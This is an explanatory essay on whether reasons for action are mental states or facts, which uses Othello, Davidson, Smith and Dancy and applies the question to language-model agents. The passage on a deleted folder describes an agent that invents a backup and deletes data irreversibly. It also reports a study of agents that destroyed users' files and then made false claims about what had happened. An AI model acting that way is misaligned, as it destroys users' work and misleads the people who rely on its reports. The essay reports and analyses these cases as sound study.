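# Are an AI System's Reasons Mental States or Facts? Psychologism, Non-Psychologism and Acting on False Premises

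## What is a motivating reason, and what is in dispute?

A motivating reason is a reason for which someone acts. If a neighbour asks a woman why she is taking an umbrella, she may give her motivating reason by answering that it is raining. Philosophers of action broadly agree that people act for reasons in this way, but they disagree about what sort of thing the reason is. Some say it is a mental state, such as the woman's belief that it is raining, while others say it is the fact that it is raining. The disagreement is sharpest when people act on something false, because if it is not raining, there is no such fact to be her reason.

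Plato and Aristotle wrote about how people deliberate, and in the eighteenth century David Hume and Immanuel Kant held very different views of how far the faculty of reason can guide conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers turned from that faculty to reasons in the plural, the considerations that guide or justify particular actions, only in the past sixty years or so. Much of this interest goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963).

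Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now run commands on a computer as well as write text, and they sometimes act on claims that are false or that they made up. Whether such a system has a reason for what it does, and what that reason could be, depends partly on what a reason is when a person acts.

### Favouring, motivating and explaining

Philosophers distinguish three uses of the word "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the reason for which an agent (whoever acts) does something, whether or not it is a good reason. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why an action happened, even if the agent never considered it.

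Normative and motivating reasons often coincide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce obesity among children. That effect counts in favour of the tax and is also her reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of what she does as minister.

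Othello is the usual example of how the three kinds of reason can differ. In Shakespeare's play, Iago persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. He had no normative reason to kill her, because she was faithful, and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway. If asked why he did it, Othello would have talked about Desdemona and what she had done, but philosophers dispute whether that settles what his motivating reason was. One explanatory reason for the killing is that Othello believed she had been unfaithful. It is true that he believed this, though what he believed is false. Another explanatory reason is that Iago lied to him. Othello could not have acted in light of the lie, because he learned of it only after Desdemona was dead.

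Explanatory reasons extend well beyond people. A bridge may collapse because it has a structural flaw, and the flaw is the reason why it collapsed, but the bridge had no reason to collapse. (The example is the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby's.)

Maria Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, argues that the three labels mark roles, not three sorts of object, so a single fact can play all of them. Ada goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. The fact that there is a lecture counts in favour of her going, moves her to go, and explains why she went. The fact that she knows about the lecture also explains why she went, but on Alvarez's account it doesn't move her to go. A defender of psychologism will want to dispute this last claim. Even if that objection is right, motivating and explaining are still distinct, because on anyone's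 view Iago's lie explains the killing without motivating it.

### The believing and what is believed

"Othello's belief" can mean two things, and Alvarez shows how this ambiguity can hide the whole dispute. It can mean Othello's believing that Desdemona was unfaithful, which is a psychological state that began when Iago deceived him and ended when he learned the truth. It can also mean what he believes, that Desdemona was unfaithful, which philosophers call the content of the belief. The content concerns Desdemona's conduct, and its truth doesn't depend on whether Othello believes it; he believed it although it was false. Two people can also believe the same content, though each is in their own state of believing it.

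Only the content of a belief can be true or false, not the state of believing it. As Alvarez points out, Othello discovers at the end of the play that what he believed about the infidelity is false, not that he never believed it. So although nobody denies that people act on their beliefs, this doesn't settle whether their reasons are their states of believing or what they believe.

A proposition is something true or false that a clause beginning with "that" can express, such as that it is raining or that Desdemona was unfaithful. A fact is something that is the case. On a dry day, people can believe, doubt or reason from the proposition that it is raining, but there is no fact that it is raining. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact is a true proposition. *Acting on a Ground*, Magnus Frei's 2016 doctoral dissertation on motivating reasons and explanation, uses "fact" to mean a true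 proposition. Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of psychologism, does not, because he holds that propositions represent how the world is, whereas a reason has to be a way the world is. On either usage, a proposition can be false but a fact cannot, and most of the argument about false belief relies only on that difference.

### Two views of the umbrella

Frei illustrates the dispute with the example of a person who picks up an umbrella. According to psychologism, the person's motivating reason is a mental state, typically the state of believing that it is raining together with a desire to stay dry. According to non-psychologism, the reason is what the person believes, that it is raining.

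Psychologism dominated the field for decades after Davidson's paper, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes it as a minority view. Some of its defenders say the reason is a fact, such as the fact that the person believes it is raining. Alvarez still counts this as psychologism, because the fact is about the agent's mind and not the weather.

When it is raining, both views can identify a reason for the person's action. Suppose instead that the sky is clear and the noise at the window came from a neighbour's hose. The person still believes that it is raining, so psychologism needs no adjustment, but non-psychologism does because there is no such fact. Its defenders have split into propositionalists, who accept that a false proposition can be a reason; factualists, who say that the person acted on a merely apparent reason; and disjunctivists, who hold that acting on knowledge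 and acting on mere belief are two different ways of acting for a reason.

One might suspect that the two sides simply use a phrase differently, and Frei half agrees. In his diagnosis psychologists use "motivating reason" for whatever explains the action, while non-psychologists use it for whatever the agent took to speak in favour of acting. Definitions can tilt the contest. If a motivating reason is by definition a consideration in the light of which someone acts, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, then Othello's jealousy and his desire for revenge drop out at the start, and psychologism is in trouble before anyone has argued against it. (The entry concedes that this usage is somewhat stipulative.)

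Frei nevertheless finds a real disagreement. Non-psychologists often assume, as psychologists do, that the reason for which someone acts must also explain the action. On that assumption, the two sides disagree about what plays this one role, and non-psychologists must say how a falsehood could explain anything. Frei would give up the assumption. Much of the dispute is about whether one can do so and still say that people act *because of* their reasons.

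### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that a computer uses to turn one stretch of text into more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the network an enormous body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For a language model, a mistake mostly means failing to predict the next piece of a text. In post-training, developers refine the network, partly by training it on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

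The input text changes from one use to the next. The context window is the text available to a model when it produces its next output, and every model has a limit on its length. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer line by line. A model with one lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compares them with the clues, and settles on coffee.

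A language-model agent is a language model that can run commands or use tools as well as write text. The model itself still produces only text, and a program around it, often called a harness, does the rest. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
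2. The model produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message instead of a tool call.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt approaches its length limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The model's reasoning goes back into the prompt along with the commands and their output, so a claim the model writes at one step becomes part of its input at the next. The harness labels reasoning and command output as different types of item, but no step in the cycle Bolin describes checks the reasoning against the output.

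Engineers and philosophers use the word "agent" differently. An engineer who calls a system an agent means that it works in a loop of this kind, which leaves open whether it acts for reasons, as Othello does.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is content that a model presents as true without support in its input, its tools or the world. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers used it for anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. Later usage shifted towards factual error. Faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy can conflict. If a model reads in a passage that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives, it might reply that he is fictional and has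 no real address. That reply contradicts the source but is correct about the world.

Liu and colleagues propose that a model hallucinates when its output implies a claim that is false by a stated standard, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. In one of their examples, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent announces that it will click Submit and tries to click a button that does not exist. Liu and colleagues call this an incorrect belief about the environment and distinguish it from a planning error, in which the beliefs are correct but the action is wrong.

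They use "belief" in a weaker sense than it has in the case of Othello. Their test covers only claims that an observer can extract from the output, so a system could fail it whether or not it has any beliefs.

Other researchers use finer categories for agents. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents, defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, uses "state hallucination" for inventing a state of affairs, such as saying that a file was created when it was not, and "action hallucination" for claiming to have done something that is not in the record.

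A premise is a claim that an agent treats as true in deciding what to do. A false premise may be a hallucination, which the model made up, or an error the agent took from a source such as an out-of-date log.

### The deleted folder

A user asks a language-model agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the folders by size and finds a large one. It writes "this folder has already been backed up", although no backup exists, and then deletes the folder.

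*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studies user reports of similar damage, including agents emptying files, overwriting source code with placeholders and destroying personal data that had no backup. Among the reports that make clear whether the user could recover the files, 23% describe total loss and 17% partial loss. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 11% it made false claims about what had happened, such as invented test results or recovery steps. The researchers call this lying, a word that attributes substantial mental capacities to the agent. Because the figures come from people who had something to complain about, they describe the damage but cannot show how often agents cause it.

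Two of the three questions about Othello are fairly easy to answer in this case. The full disk was a normative reason to delete something, but there was no backup to count in favour of deleting this folder. There are many explanatory reasons, including the user's request for space, the folder's size and the training that gave the model its weights. The sentence about the backup was in the context window when the model produced the command and may have influenced it, though its position just before the deletion does not prove that it did.

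The motivating reason is much harder to identify. A defender of psychologism would look for a state of the system that amounts to believing that the folder had a backup, along with something like a desire to free space, and it is not obvious that a language model has either. A defender of non-psychologism would look to what the agent treated as true, that the folder had a backup, but this is not a fact. The written sentence is a string of words, not a mental state or a fact about the folder. It might express the agent's premise, or help to produce the deletion, or do neither. The agent may also have had no motivating reason, in which case its deletion of the folder has an explanation only in the sense that a bridge's collapse has one.

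## Why think that reasons are mental states?

Psychologism easily accounts for actions based on false beliefs, but the classic argument for it doesn't depend on such cases. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson describes flipping a switch because he wants to turn on the light. By flipping it, he also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. According to Davidson, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action under different descriptions. His desire to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler.

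A reason therefore explains an action only under some description of it, and Davidson builds this into what he calls the *primary reason*. An agent's primary reason for an action, under a given description, consists of

- a pro-attitude towards actions that have a certain property, and
- a belief that this action, under that description, has the property.

"Pro-attitude" covers anything from a passing urge to a moral principle, a social convention or an economic prejudice. A person can have a pro-attitude towards an action without thinking it worthwhile. In Davidson's example, a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever believing it worth doing.

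People rarely state both the attitude and the belief behind an action. Somebody who says she is pulling up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn needn't add that weeding improves lawns. Sometimes people state neither, as when they explain pouring someone a drink by saying "It will soothe your nerves." Davidson treats such remarks as indirect ways of indicating a belief and an attitude. Suppose that Jack steps on Jill's toes because she stepped on his. The fact that she stepped on his toes explains his action only if he believes she did, and his belief explains his action even if it is false.

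### Having a reason and acting on it

Many philosophers in 1963 thought that a reason could not be a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the question, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of the kneeling. On their view, a reason makes sense of an action by fitting it into a pattern. For example, when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn, we understand what the movement was.

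Davidson agrees that reasons do this, but he thinks it leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a domestic example of the point. Someone vacuums the house early in the morning. She knows that she won't have time later, and she also knows that the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour. She regards both as reasons to vacuum now, and yet she may be acting on only one of them. Each makes equally good sense of what she does, so making sense of it can't be what picks out the reason she acted on. As an argument:

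1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
2. So for something to be the reason she acted on, it is not enough that it shows what there was to be said for the action. She must have acted *because* of it.
3. The only satisfactory account of this "because" is that the reason caused the action.
4. So the reason for which a person acts is a cause of her action.

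Davidson offers the claim about causation as the best explanation available, "failing a satisfactory alternative", so someone could still produce a better one.

The conclusion is also only about causes. Davidson can move from causes to mental states because he has already defined a reason as a pair of mental states. Someone who doubts the definition needs a further premise, that nothing except the agent's mental states could be both her reason and a cause of what she does. In support of this premise, the neighbour's bad temper won't get anyone to vacuum unless they know about it, and a false proposition doesn't seem able to cause anything. But a true proposition might correspond to a fact that causes the action by way of the agent's belief. A non-psychologist could also say that her believing is the cause and what she believes is the reason. They would then need to explain what it is to act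 *because* of a reason, and the lasting effect of Davidson's argument is to make this explanation necessary.

Davidson still had to answer the arguments that had convinced his contemporaries that reasons are not causes. One was that beliefs and desires are standing states, whereas causes are events. He replies that people often cite states as causes, as when they say a plate broke because it had a crack, and that there is usually an associated event as well, as when a driver notices his turn coming up and signals.

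Another objection was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, while wanting to turn on the light seems connected by its meaning to turning it on. Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, and that two events can be cause and effect even when their descriptions are logically connected. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true in virtue of its wording, but it still describes an event that caused the fire.

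The objection from laws is harder to answer. Causes seem to require general laws, and there is no law that people who receive threats do as they are told. Davidson accepts this, and doesn't think more research would turn our rough generalisations about reasons into laws. But a person can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He argues that the causal claim requires only that *some* law covers the two events under *some* description. Those descriptions might be neurological or chemical, and need not include the words "reason" or "action".

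Causation is necessary on this account, but Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't enough. Suppose a waiter wants to spoil a banquet and believes that dropping his tray would do it. The idea agitates him so much that the tray slips from his hands. His desire and belief caused the crash, but he didn't drop the tray for a reason, because he didn't drop it intentionally. The mental states have to cause the action in the right way, and it has proved hard to say what that way is.

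### Goals and desires

On the Humean theory of motivation, a motivating reason to do one thing always consists of a desire to do some further thing and a belief that doing the first would be a way of doing the second. The woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry and believes that she will if she takes it. Michael Smith defends this theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). A man who visits a sick friend because he is convinced that he ought to may feel no desire to go, but Smith argues that he must still have one in the sense that matters.

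Some psychological factors that help explain an action are not part of the agent's motivating reason. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate Smith's distinctions with a drunk who keeps standing on someone's foot. He has a normative reason to get off. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that standing there hurts them. His drunkenness is the reason why he thinks this is the best way to hurt them, but it is not part of his motivating reason.

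Smith's argument relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. Anscombe gave the usual illustration in *Intention*. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what the man bought. A belief is like the record because it ought to fit the world, while a desire is like the list because the world has to change to fit it.

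Smith turns the metaphor into a claim about how the two states behave. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so. A desire that something be so tends to survive the same perception, and disposes the person to bring it about. A woman who looks out at a blue sky stops believing that it is raining. If she notices that she is getting wet, she does not stop wanting to be dry; she looks for shelter. He then argues:

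1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.
4. So having a motivating reason is, among other things, desiring.

The man at his friend's bedside has a goal, so he has a desire, even if he doesn't feel like being there. "Desire" here means any state that plays the right role in producing action, not a craving. Because Smith defines belief and desire by what they tend to do, he leaves open what sort of thing could have them.

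Philip Pettit replied within the year in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987). He praised Smith for clarifying the debate but maintained that Smith had missed its central issue and that his arguments would not settle it for the Humean side. Others have objected that no single notion of direction of fit supports every step of the argument. The claim that the world *must* fit a goal sounds like a standard, of the kind by which a shopping basket can have the wrong things in it, whereas the definition of desire concerns only what states tend to do. If these are different notions, the step from having a goal to having a desire is not secure.

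Smith's argument leaves a more serious gap on the question of what reasons are. Its conclusion concerns *having* a motivating reason. Even if nobody can have one without a desire, it doesn't follow that the reason is a desire or has one as a part. Likewise, nobody can see a tree without being in a mental state, but the tree isn't a mental state.

Smith now concedes part of this. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) describes an agent who wants to help people in need, believes that a certain person is in need, and helps. In deliberating, the agent attends to the fact, or supposed fact, that this person needs help. The desire and the belief stay in the background and cause the action, a picture Smith and Pettit had drawn in 1990. Smith accepts that the consideration in the foreground is motivating, in a sense, but he thinks it motivates only because of its relation to the states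 behind it. He therefore treats the view that reasons are considerations as an "addendum" to psychologism, not a rival. He adds that considerations are available only to agents who can deliberate, so we still need mental states to explain what other agents do.

A non-psychologist can agree with nearly all of this. Even if the desire and belief explain why the consideration moves the agent, the consideration may still be what she acts on. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the mental states or the consideration the "motivating reason", which is where Frei located much of the dispute. The point about agents that cannot deliberate is harder for a non-psychologist to accommodate, unless she denies that such agents act for reasons.

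### The argument from error

Bernard Williams gave the standard example in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin. It contains petrol, which he mixes with tonic and drinks. It would be odd to say that there was a reason for him to drink petrol. Yet we explain his drinking it in the same way we explain other things that people do for reasons. Williams concluded that whether an agent's belief is true or false cannot change the form of explanation appropriate to his action.

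Psychologists about reasons have made this principle the first premise of an argument:

1. The truth or falsity of an agent's belief makes no difference to the form of the explanation that suits his action.
2. When the belief is false, the explanation has to cite the agent's believing it, because there is no fact to cite.
3. So when the belief is true, the explanation has to cite his believing it too.
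4. An agent's motivating reason is whatever an explanation of this kind cites.
5. So motivating reasons are always mental states.

Suppose a second man in another bar has the same thirst and the same thoughts, but is given real gin. Until the first swallow, the two men do the same thing, and nothing either is aware of distinguishes them. It would be strange if a fact about the bottle motivated the second man while a mental state motivated the first.

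In *Psychologism, Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, Eric Wiland (2003) grants that Williams's principle seems to imply that we must always cite the agent's beliefs, but argues that the standard argument built on it fails to establish psychologism. This leaves the case for psychologism weaker than it looks.

One could resist this argument in at least three ways. First, we could meet the principle's demand for a single form of explanation by citing what both drinkers believed, that the bottle contained gin, rather than their believing it. This would commit us to explaining the petrol drinker's action by something false. Second, we could accept that the believing always explains the action but deny that it is the agent's reason. Iago's lie explains the murder of Desdemona, but it wasn't Othello's reason. The third and most radical reply is to reject the principle, and ordinary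 speech gives this some support. We readily say that the lucky man drank from the bottle because it contained gin, but we say that the other drank only because he *thought* it did.

In *Psychologism and Anti-psychologism about Motivating Reasons* (2018), Wiland himself holds that motivating reasons are typically not purely psychological but have an important psychological element. He favours naïve action theory, which explains an action by a larger action under way, as when someone breaks eggs because she is making an omelette. Such a theory can explain the petrol drinker's action by starting from the fact that he was making himself a gin and tonic, or at least trying to.

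### Facts about the agent's mind

One version of psychologism holds that reasons are facts about the agent's mind. On this view, the petrol drinker's reason is the fact that he believes the bottle contains gin. It is a fact that he has this belief even though the belief is false, so his mistake poses no problem for the view. The view also partly meets Dancy's demand that a motivating reason be the sort of thing that could be a good reason, since facts can favour actions and, according to Dancy, mental states cannot.

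John Hyman objects that people are rarely moved by the fact that they believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of an exception, a man who decides to see his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him. This man is moved by a fact about his own mind. Someone with the same conviction who goes to the police is worried about the security services, not about his convictions. If a person's reason were always the fact that he believes something, the same fact would have moved both men, even though their reasons differ.

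A defender might reply that the two people want different things, one treatment and the other protection. That explains why they go to different places, but not why one treats their own belief as a symptom while the other treats theirs as information about who is outside.

The objection also counts against the original version, on which the reason is the state of believing, if an agent must have her reason in mind when she acts on it. Many non-psychologists assume that she must. Wolfgang Freitag defends psychologism by arguing that they are wrong.

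### What "because" does

A woman called Mary, in Freitag (2024), *Reasons and 'because'*, says that she is going to London because John is there. She mentions John's whereabouts and not her own state of mind, and non-psychologists have taken answers like hers as evidence for their view. Freitag reconstructs their reasoning:

1. Mary is concerned with the proposition that John is in London.
2. The reason Mary gives is the proposition she is concerned with.
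3. Mary's motivating reason is the reason she gives.
4. So her motivating reason is the proposition that John is in London.

Freitag accepts that Mary is thinking about John and that, if she is sincere, she gives her real reason. He rejects the claim that this reason is the proposition she has in mind. He suggests that non-psychologists find this claim natural because they take Mary to be reporting a relation between John's being in London and her trip, as if she were proposing a hypothesis about herself.

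To show that she isn't, he compares her remark with a real hypothesis. If Mary says after a lecture on neurophysiology that she is going to London because certain neurons have fired, she could add "probably" to her explanation. But it would be bizarre for her to say that she is going to London *probably* because John is there, as though she had to guess at the explanation of her own behavior.

The two remarks also differ in how Mary would respond to new information. If she learns that the neurons did not fire, she still believes that she intends to travel, but she drops that explanation and looks for another. Now suppose her friend Julie had reported seeing John on Piccadilly, and Mary discovers that Julie had mistaken another man for him. Mary unpacks, rather than carrying on packing while she looks for a better explanation of why she is leaving. If she learns only that John has a double,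 so that Julie might have been wrong, her resolve weakens along with her confidence that Julie saw him, and she will put up with less trouble to make the journey.

Freitag concludes that when Mary gives a reason, she displays a connection rather than describing it. "I'll go to London" expresses an intention, "John is there" expresses a belief, and "because" indicates that the intention rests on the belief. The reason she gives is therefore her belief, which she expresses by talking about John. Other people can't express Mary's belief for her, so to report the same reason they have to mention the belief, by saying that she is going because she believes that John is there.

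When an observer, Marty, says "Mary goes to London because John is there", he is stating an explanation. But Freitag points out that Marty's sentence could be true if John had lured Mary to the city by having Julie tell her, falsely, that Joan was there. It could also be true if John were a scientific genius who controlled Mary's neurons from a distance, in which case she would have no reason at all. Since a sentence like Marty's can be true without naming Mary's reason, non-psychologists can't infer her reason from it.

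Freitag's account of how Mary's intention depends on her belief is convincing, but non-psychologists can accept this dependence. Many of them already say that believing something is a condition of acting on it, just as having a ticket is a condition of boarding a train but not the purpose of the trip. Mary's intention would then collapse along with her belief whether the belief was her reason or only gave her access to it. To get from dependence to psychologism, Freitag needs the assumption that the reason given is whatever "because" operates on. He calls this natural, but an opponent can reject it while accepting everything else. He does establish that a person can give a reason without thinking about her own mind, even if her reason is a mental state. That answers Hyman's objection to the original version of psychologism, but not to the version that takes reasons to be psychological facts,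 since the man who goes to the police is not treating any fact about himself as his reason.

### Could good reasons be mental states too?

Davidson and Smith apply psychologism only to motivating reasons. The resulting view, that motivating reasons are mental states and normative reasons are facts, is common enough for Veli Mitova to call it the Standard Story. In *Clearing space for extreme psychologism about reasons*, Mitova (2016) argues that it is a mistake to treat the two kinds of reason as different kinds of thing. Factualists avoid the mistake by treating both as facts, but she thinks that treating motivating reasons as facts commits them to claims about what exists that are hard to accept. She concludes that philosophers should take seriously the remaining option, that normative reasons are mental states too.

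An argument by elimination has to consider every option, and propositionalists would add that both kinds of reason might be propositions, with the difference that a normative reason has to be true. Extreme psychologism also has trouble with reasons that a person doesn't know about. If a bridge has collapsed, that seems to be a reason for an approaching driver to turn back even if she hasn't heard about it, and it is hard to see which of her mental states could be that reason.

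Tying normative reasons to the agent's point of view has some independent support. In an example of Judith Thomson's, a person who flips a light switch at home will badly burn a neighbour through a coincidence that nobody could foresee. Many philosophers are reluctant to say that the person ought not to flip the switch, and some infer that a fact bears on what we ought to do only if we know or could know it. They still take the reason to be the fact, not our knowledge of it, so they would need a further argument to accept Mitova's view.

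## Why think that reasons are what the agent believes?

A driver who hears that the bridge ahead has collapsed will probably think about the bridge, the next crossing and the length of the detour. She is unlikely to think about the fact that she believes the bridge has collapsed. Non-psychologists take this as evidence about her reason for turning back. Their argument from deliberation goes roughly like this:

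1. An agent's motivating reason is whatever seemed to her to make the action appropriate.
2. Whatever seemed to make it appropriate would appear as a premise if she set out her reasoning.
3. Such premises are nearly always about the world and hardly ever about her own beliefs.
4. So her motivating reason is nearly always something she believes, and hardly ever her believing it.

The agent need not have reasoned consciously. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, asks what would appear in a reconstruction of the agent's reasoning, so the argument also covers a driver who turns back without pausing to think. It covers Othello too, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even when overcome by jealousy he considers what Desdemona has or hasn't done, not whether he believes this or that.

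Smith and Freitag could accept the third premise, since both agree that agents attend to the world when they decide what to do, but they would dispute the first. Smith holds that the consideration in the foreground motivates an agent only because of the desire and belief behind it, and Freitag holds that the reason a person gives is the belief she expresses. The argument from deliberation therefore shows what agents think about, but its defenders must argue separately that agents' reasons are among those things.

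Alvarez supports this view with the case of a woman who gives her cousin money because he tells her that he needs it for the rent, when he really wants a plasma television. When she finds out, she learns, as Othello did, that what she believed was false, not that she never believed it. She also learns that something false moved her, so Alvarez concludes that what moved her was what she believed. This is not decisive, because a defender of psychologism can say that her state of believing moved her and that she has now learned that its content was false.

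Hyman's example of a man who consults a doctor about his own convictions shows that a person's believing something can occasionally be his reason. Stout's *Internalising Practical Reasons* (2004) discusses a similar example from Dancy, in which a climber who believes a cliff is crumbling avoids it because the belief will make him nervous and more likely to fall. His reason would be just as good if the cliff were sound. Defenders of psychologism can say that a belief about his own belief moves him. But they must then say that when an ordinary climber avoids a cliff because it is crumbling, his reason is a mental state he isn't thinking about.

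Stout's other example is a football referee. Leaving injury time aside, he must blow the final whistle when 90 minutes have been played, not when he *believes* they have. If the rule were about his belief, a referee who misread his watch and blew after 85 minutes would have applied it correctly. So the fact that would justify blowing the whistle is about the match, and Dancy's main argument against psychologism starts from facts of this kind.

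### Acting for a good reason

Many psychologists about motivating reasons accept that normative reasons are facts. Dancy (2000), in *Practical Reality*, argues that the orthodox picture makes it impossible to understand how anyone can act for a good reason. His "normative constraint" requires a motivating reason to be the sort of thing that could be among the reasons in favour of the action. Spelled out, the argument is:

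1. People sometimes act for good reasons. In such cases, the reason for which someone acts is a reason in favour of acting that way.
2. So a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that can favour an action.
3. Only something that is the case, or could be the case, can favour an action.
4. A mental state is not something that is or could be the case.
5. So motivating reasons are not mental states.

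The fourth step depends on a distinction between a state and the fact that someone is in it. It can be the case *that the lender believes her cousin*, but her state of believing is something she has, like a headache. Stout similarly argues that if a reason justifies an action, we should be able to infer from it that the action is the thing to do, and nobody can infer anything from a state of believing, any more than from a mountain.

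Defenders of psychologism who say that reasons are facts about the agent's mind escape this argument as it stands, but such facts seldom favour the action, except in cases like that of the nervous climber. The cousin's need for money favours giving it to him, and the woman's belief that he needs it is a different fact that does not. If people's reasons were always facts about their minds, they would hardly ever act for the reasons that make their actions worth doing.

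Smith can answer more simply that motivating reasons only explain what people do and have no part in justifying it. Dancy complains that a version of psychologism that ties motivating reasons to justifying ones through the content of a belief "simply awards itself the concept of a good motivating reason". Stout thinks this complaint doesn't apply to Smith, who doesn't claim that motivating reasons are good or bad in that sense.

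Stout has a different objection to Smith. If the facts that favour an action must first produce beliefs and desires, which then cause the movement, acting would consist of a rational stage in which nothing happens in the world, followed by an active stage that is merely a causal response. Stout wants the facts themselves to figure in the causal explanation of the action. He compares them to the distance between two bodies, which helps to explain the force between them although gravity does the pulling. A defender of psychologism might answer that beliefs and intentions keep guiding an action after they start it, as the driver's do while she looks for the next crossing, so the second stage is rational too.

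### Correspondence without identity

Dancy's first step may mean that the good reason and the person's reason are identical, or only that they match. Mantel (2014), in *No reason for identity*, argues that philosophers have treated the first reading as a truism without a convincing argument for it. She proposes that a motivating reason *represents* a normative reason. On this view, when the cousin really is in need, his need favours the gift and the woman's motivating reason represents that need. She acts for a good reason, even though what favours the gift and what motivates her are different things.

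This lets a defender of psychologism meet the normative constraint by saying that a mental state can correspond to a good reason without being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the proposal is ambiguous. If it means that people are motivated by the *contents* of their mental states, it meets the constraint but abandons psychologism, because contents are not mental states. If it means that a mental state with the right content can itself be a good reason, it contradicts Dancy without answering his argument.

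A psychologist might reject both readings and say that "acting for a good reason" just means being moved by a state that correctly represents one, in which case the state doesn't have to be good in Dancy's sense. Mantel herself argues in *Determined by Reasons* (2018) that motivating reasons are the contents of beliefs and normative reasons are states of affairs in the world. She thinks the two differ because contents are more finely divided than states of affairs. Someone who doesn't know that water is H2O might pour a liquid into a pot because it is water, but not because it is H2O, although these are the same fact about the liquid. So Mantel is not a psychologist in Davidson and Smith's sense, and psychologists who borrow her idea of correspondence need their own reasons for preferring the state to its content.

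Kiesewetter (2018), in *Normative und motivierende Gründe*, a commentary on Mantel's book, replies with what he calls a simple argument:

1. When someone acts for a normative reason, that normative reason is a reason for which she acts.
2. A reason for which someone acts is a motivating reason.
3. So when someone acts for a normative reason, that normative reason is a motivating reason.

Kiesewetter regards the first premise as trivial and the second as true by a common definition. He thinks that to resist the argument, Mantel has to say that "acting for a reason" is ambiguous between two different phenomena. Her theory also implies that anyone who acts for a normative reason acts for two reasons, one in the world and one in her thoughts, yet the woman who helps her cousin seems to have only one.

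Mantel anticipated something like this in her 2014 paper, remarking that calling a normative reason that motivates a "motivating reason" would be only a verbal victory. She seems to be right, because the simple argument settles what to call the cousin's need but not whether the woman's thought of his need also deserves the name. Kiesewetter suggests a way for his own side to avoid that question. "Her reason was that he was in need" might mean only that she acted because she represented his need as a normative reason. If so, the sentence doesn't commit anyone to an object called a motivating reason, and there is no such object whose nature philosophers could dispute.

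### What the believing does

Whatever her reason is, the woman would not have given her cousin money if she hadn't believed that he needed it. Non-psychologists usually treat her believing this as an enabling condition, which must be in place for a consideration to move the agent but is not part of the reason. Alvarez compares it to shopping. A shopper must have money to pay with it, but she pays with the money, not with her having it.

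Dancy considers this treatment of belief. According to Stout, Dancy offers no argument against it but prefers another reading of explanations that mention a belief. If we say that the woman gave the money because she believed her cousin needed it, Dancy takes us to mean that she gave it because, as she believed, he needed it. The two readings differ mainly over false beliefs, and neither treats the believing as the agent's reason. Stout favours something closer to the first. The referee who believes that time is up is working on the assumption that it is. His believing this is part of how his decision-making is operating, not one of the things he takes into account.

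Appealing to enabling conditions doesn't answer Davidson's challenge, however. The person vacuuming early in the morning has both beliefs, so both considerations could move her, yet she may be acting on only one. Non-psychologists still have to say what makes that one her reason, and it is hard to see how they could do so without mentioning something about her psychology. They can do that consistently, provided they treat it as what connects her to her reason and not as the reason itself.

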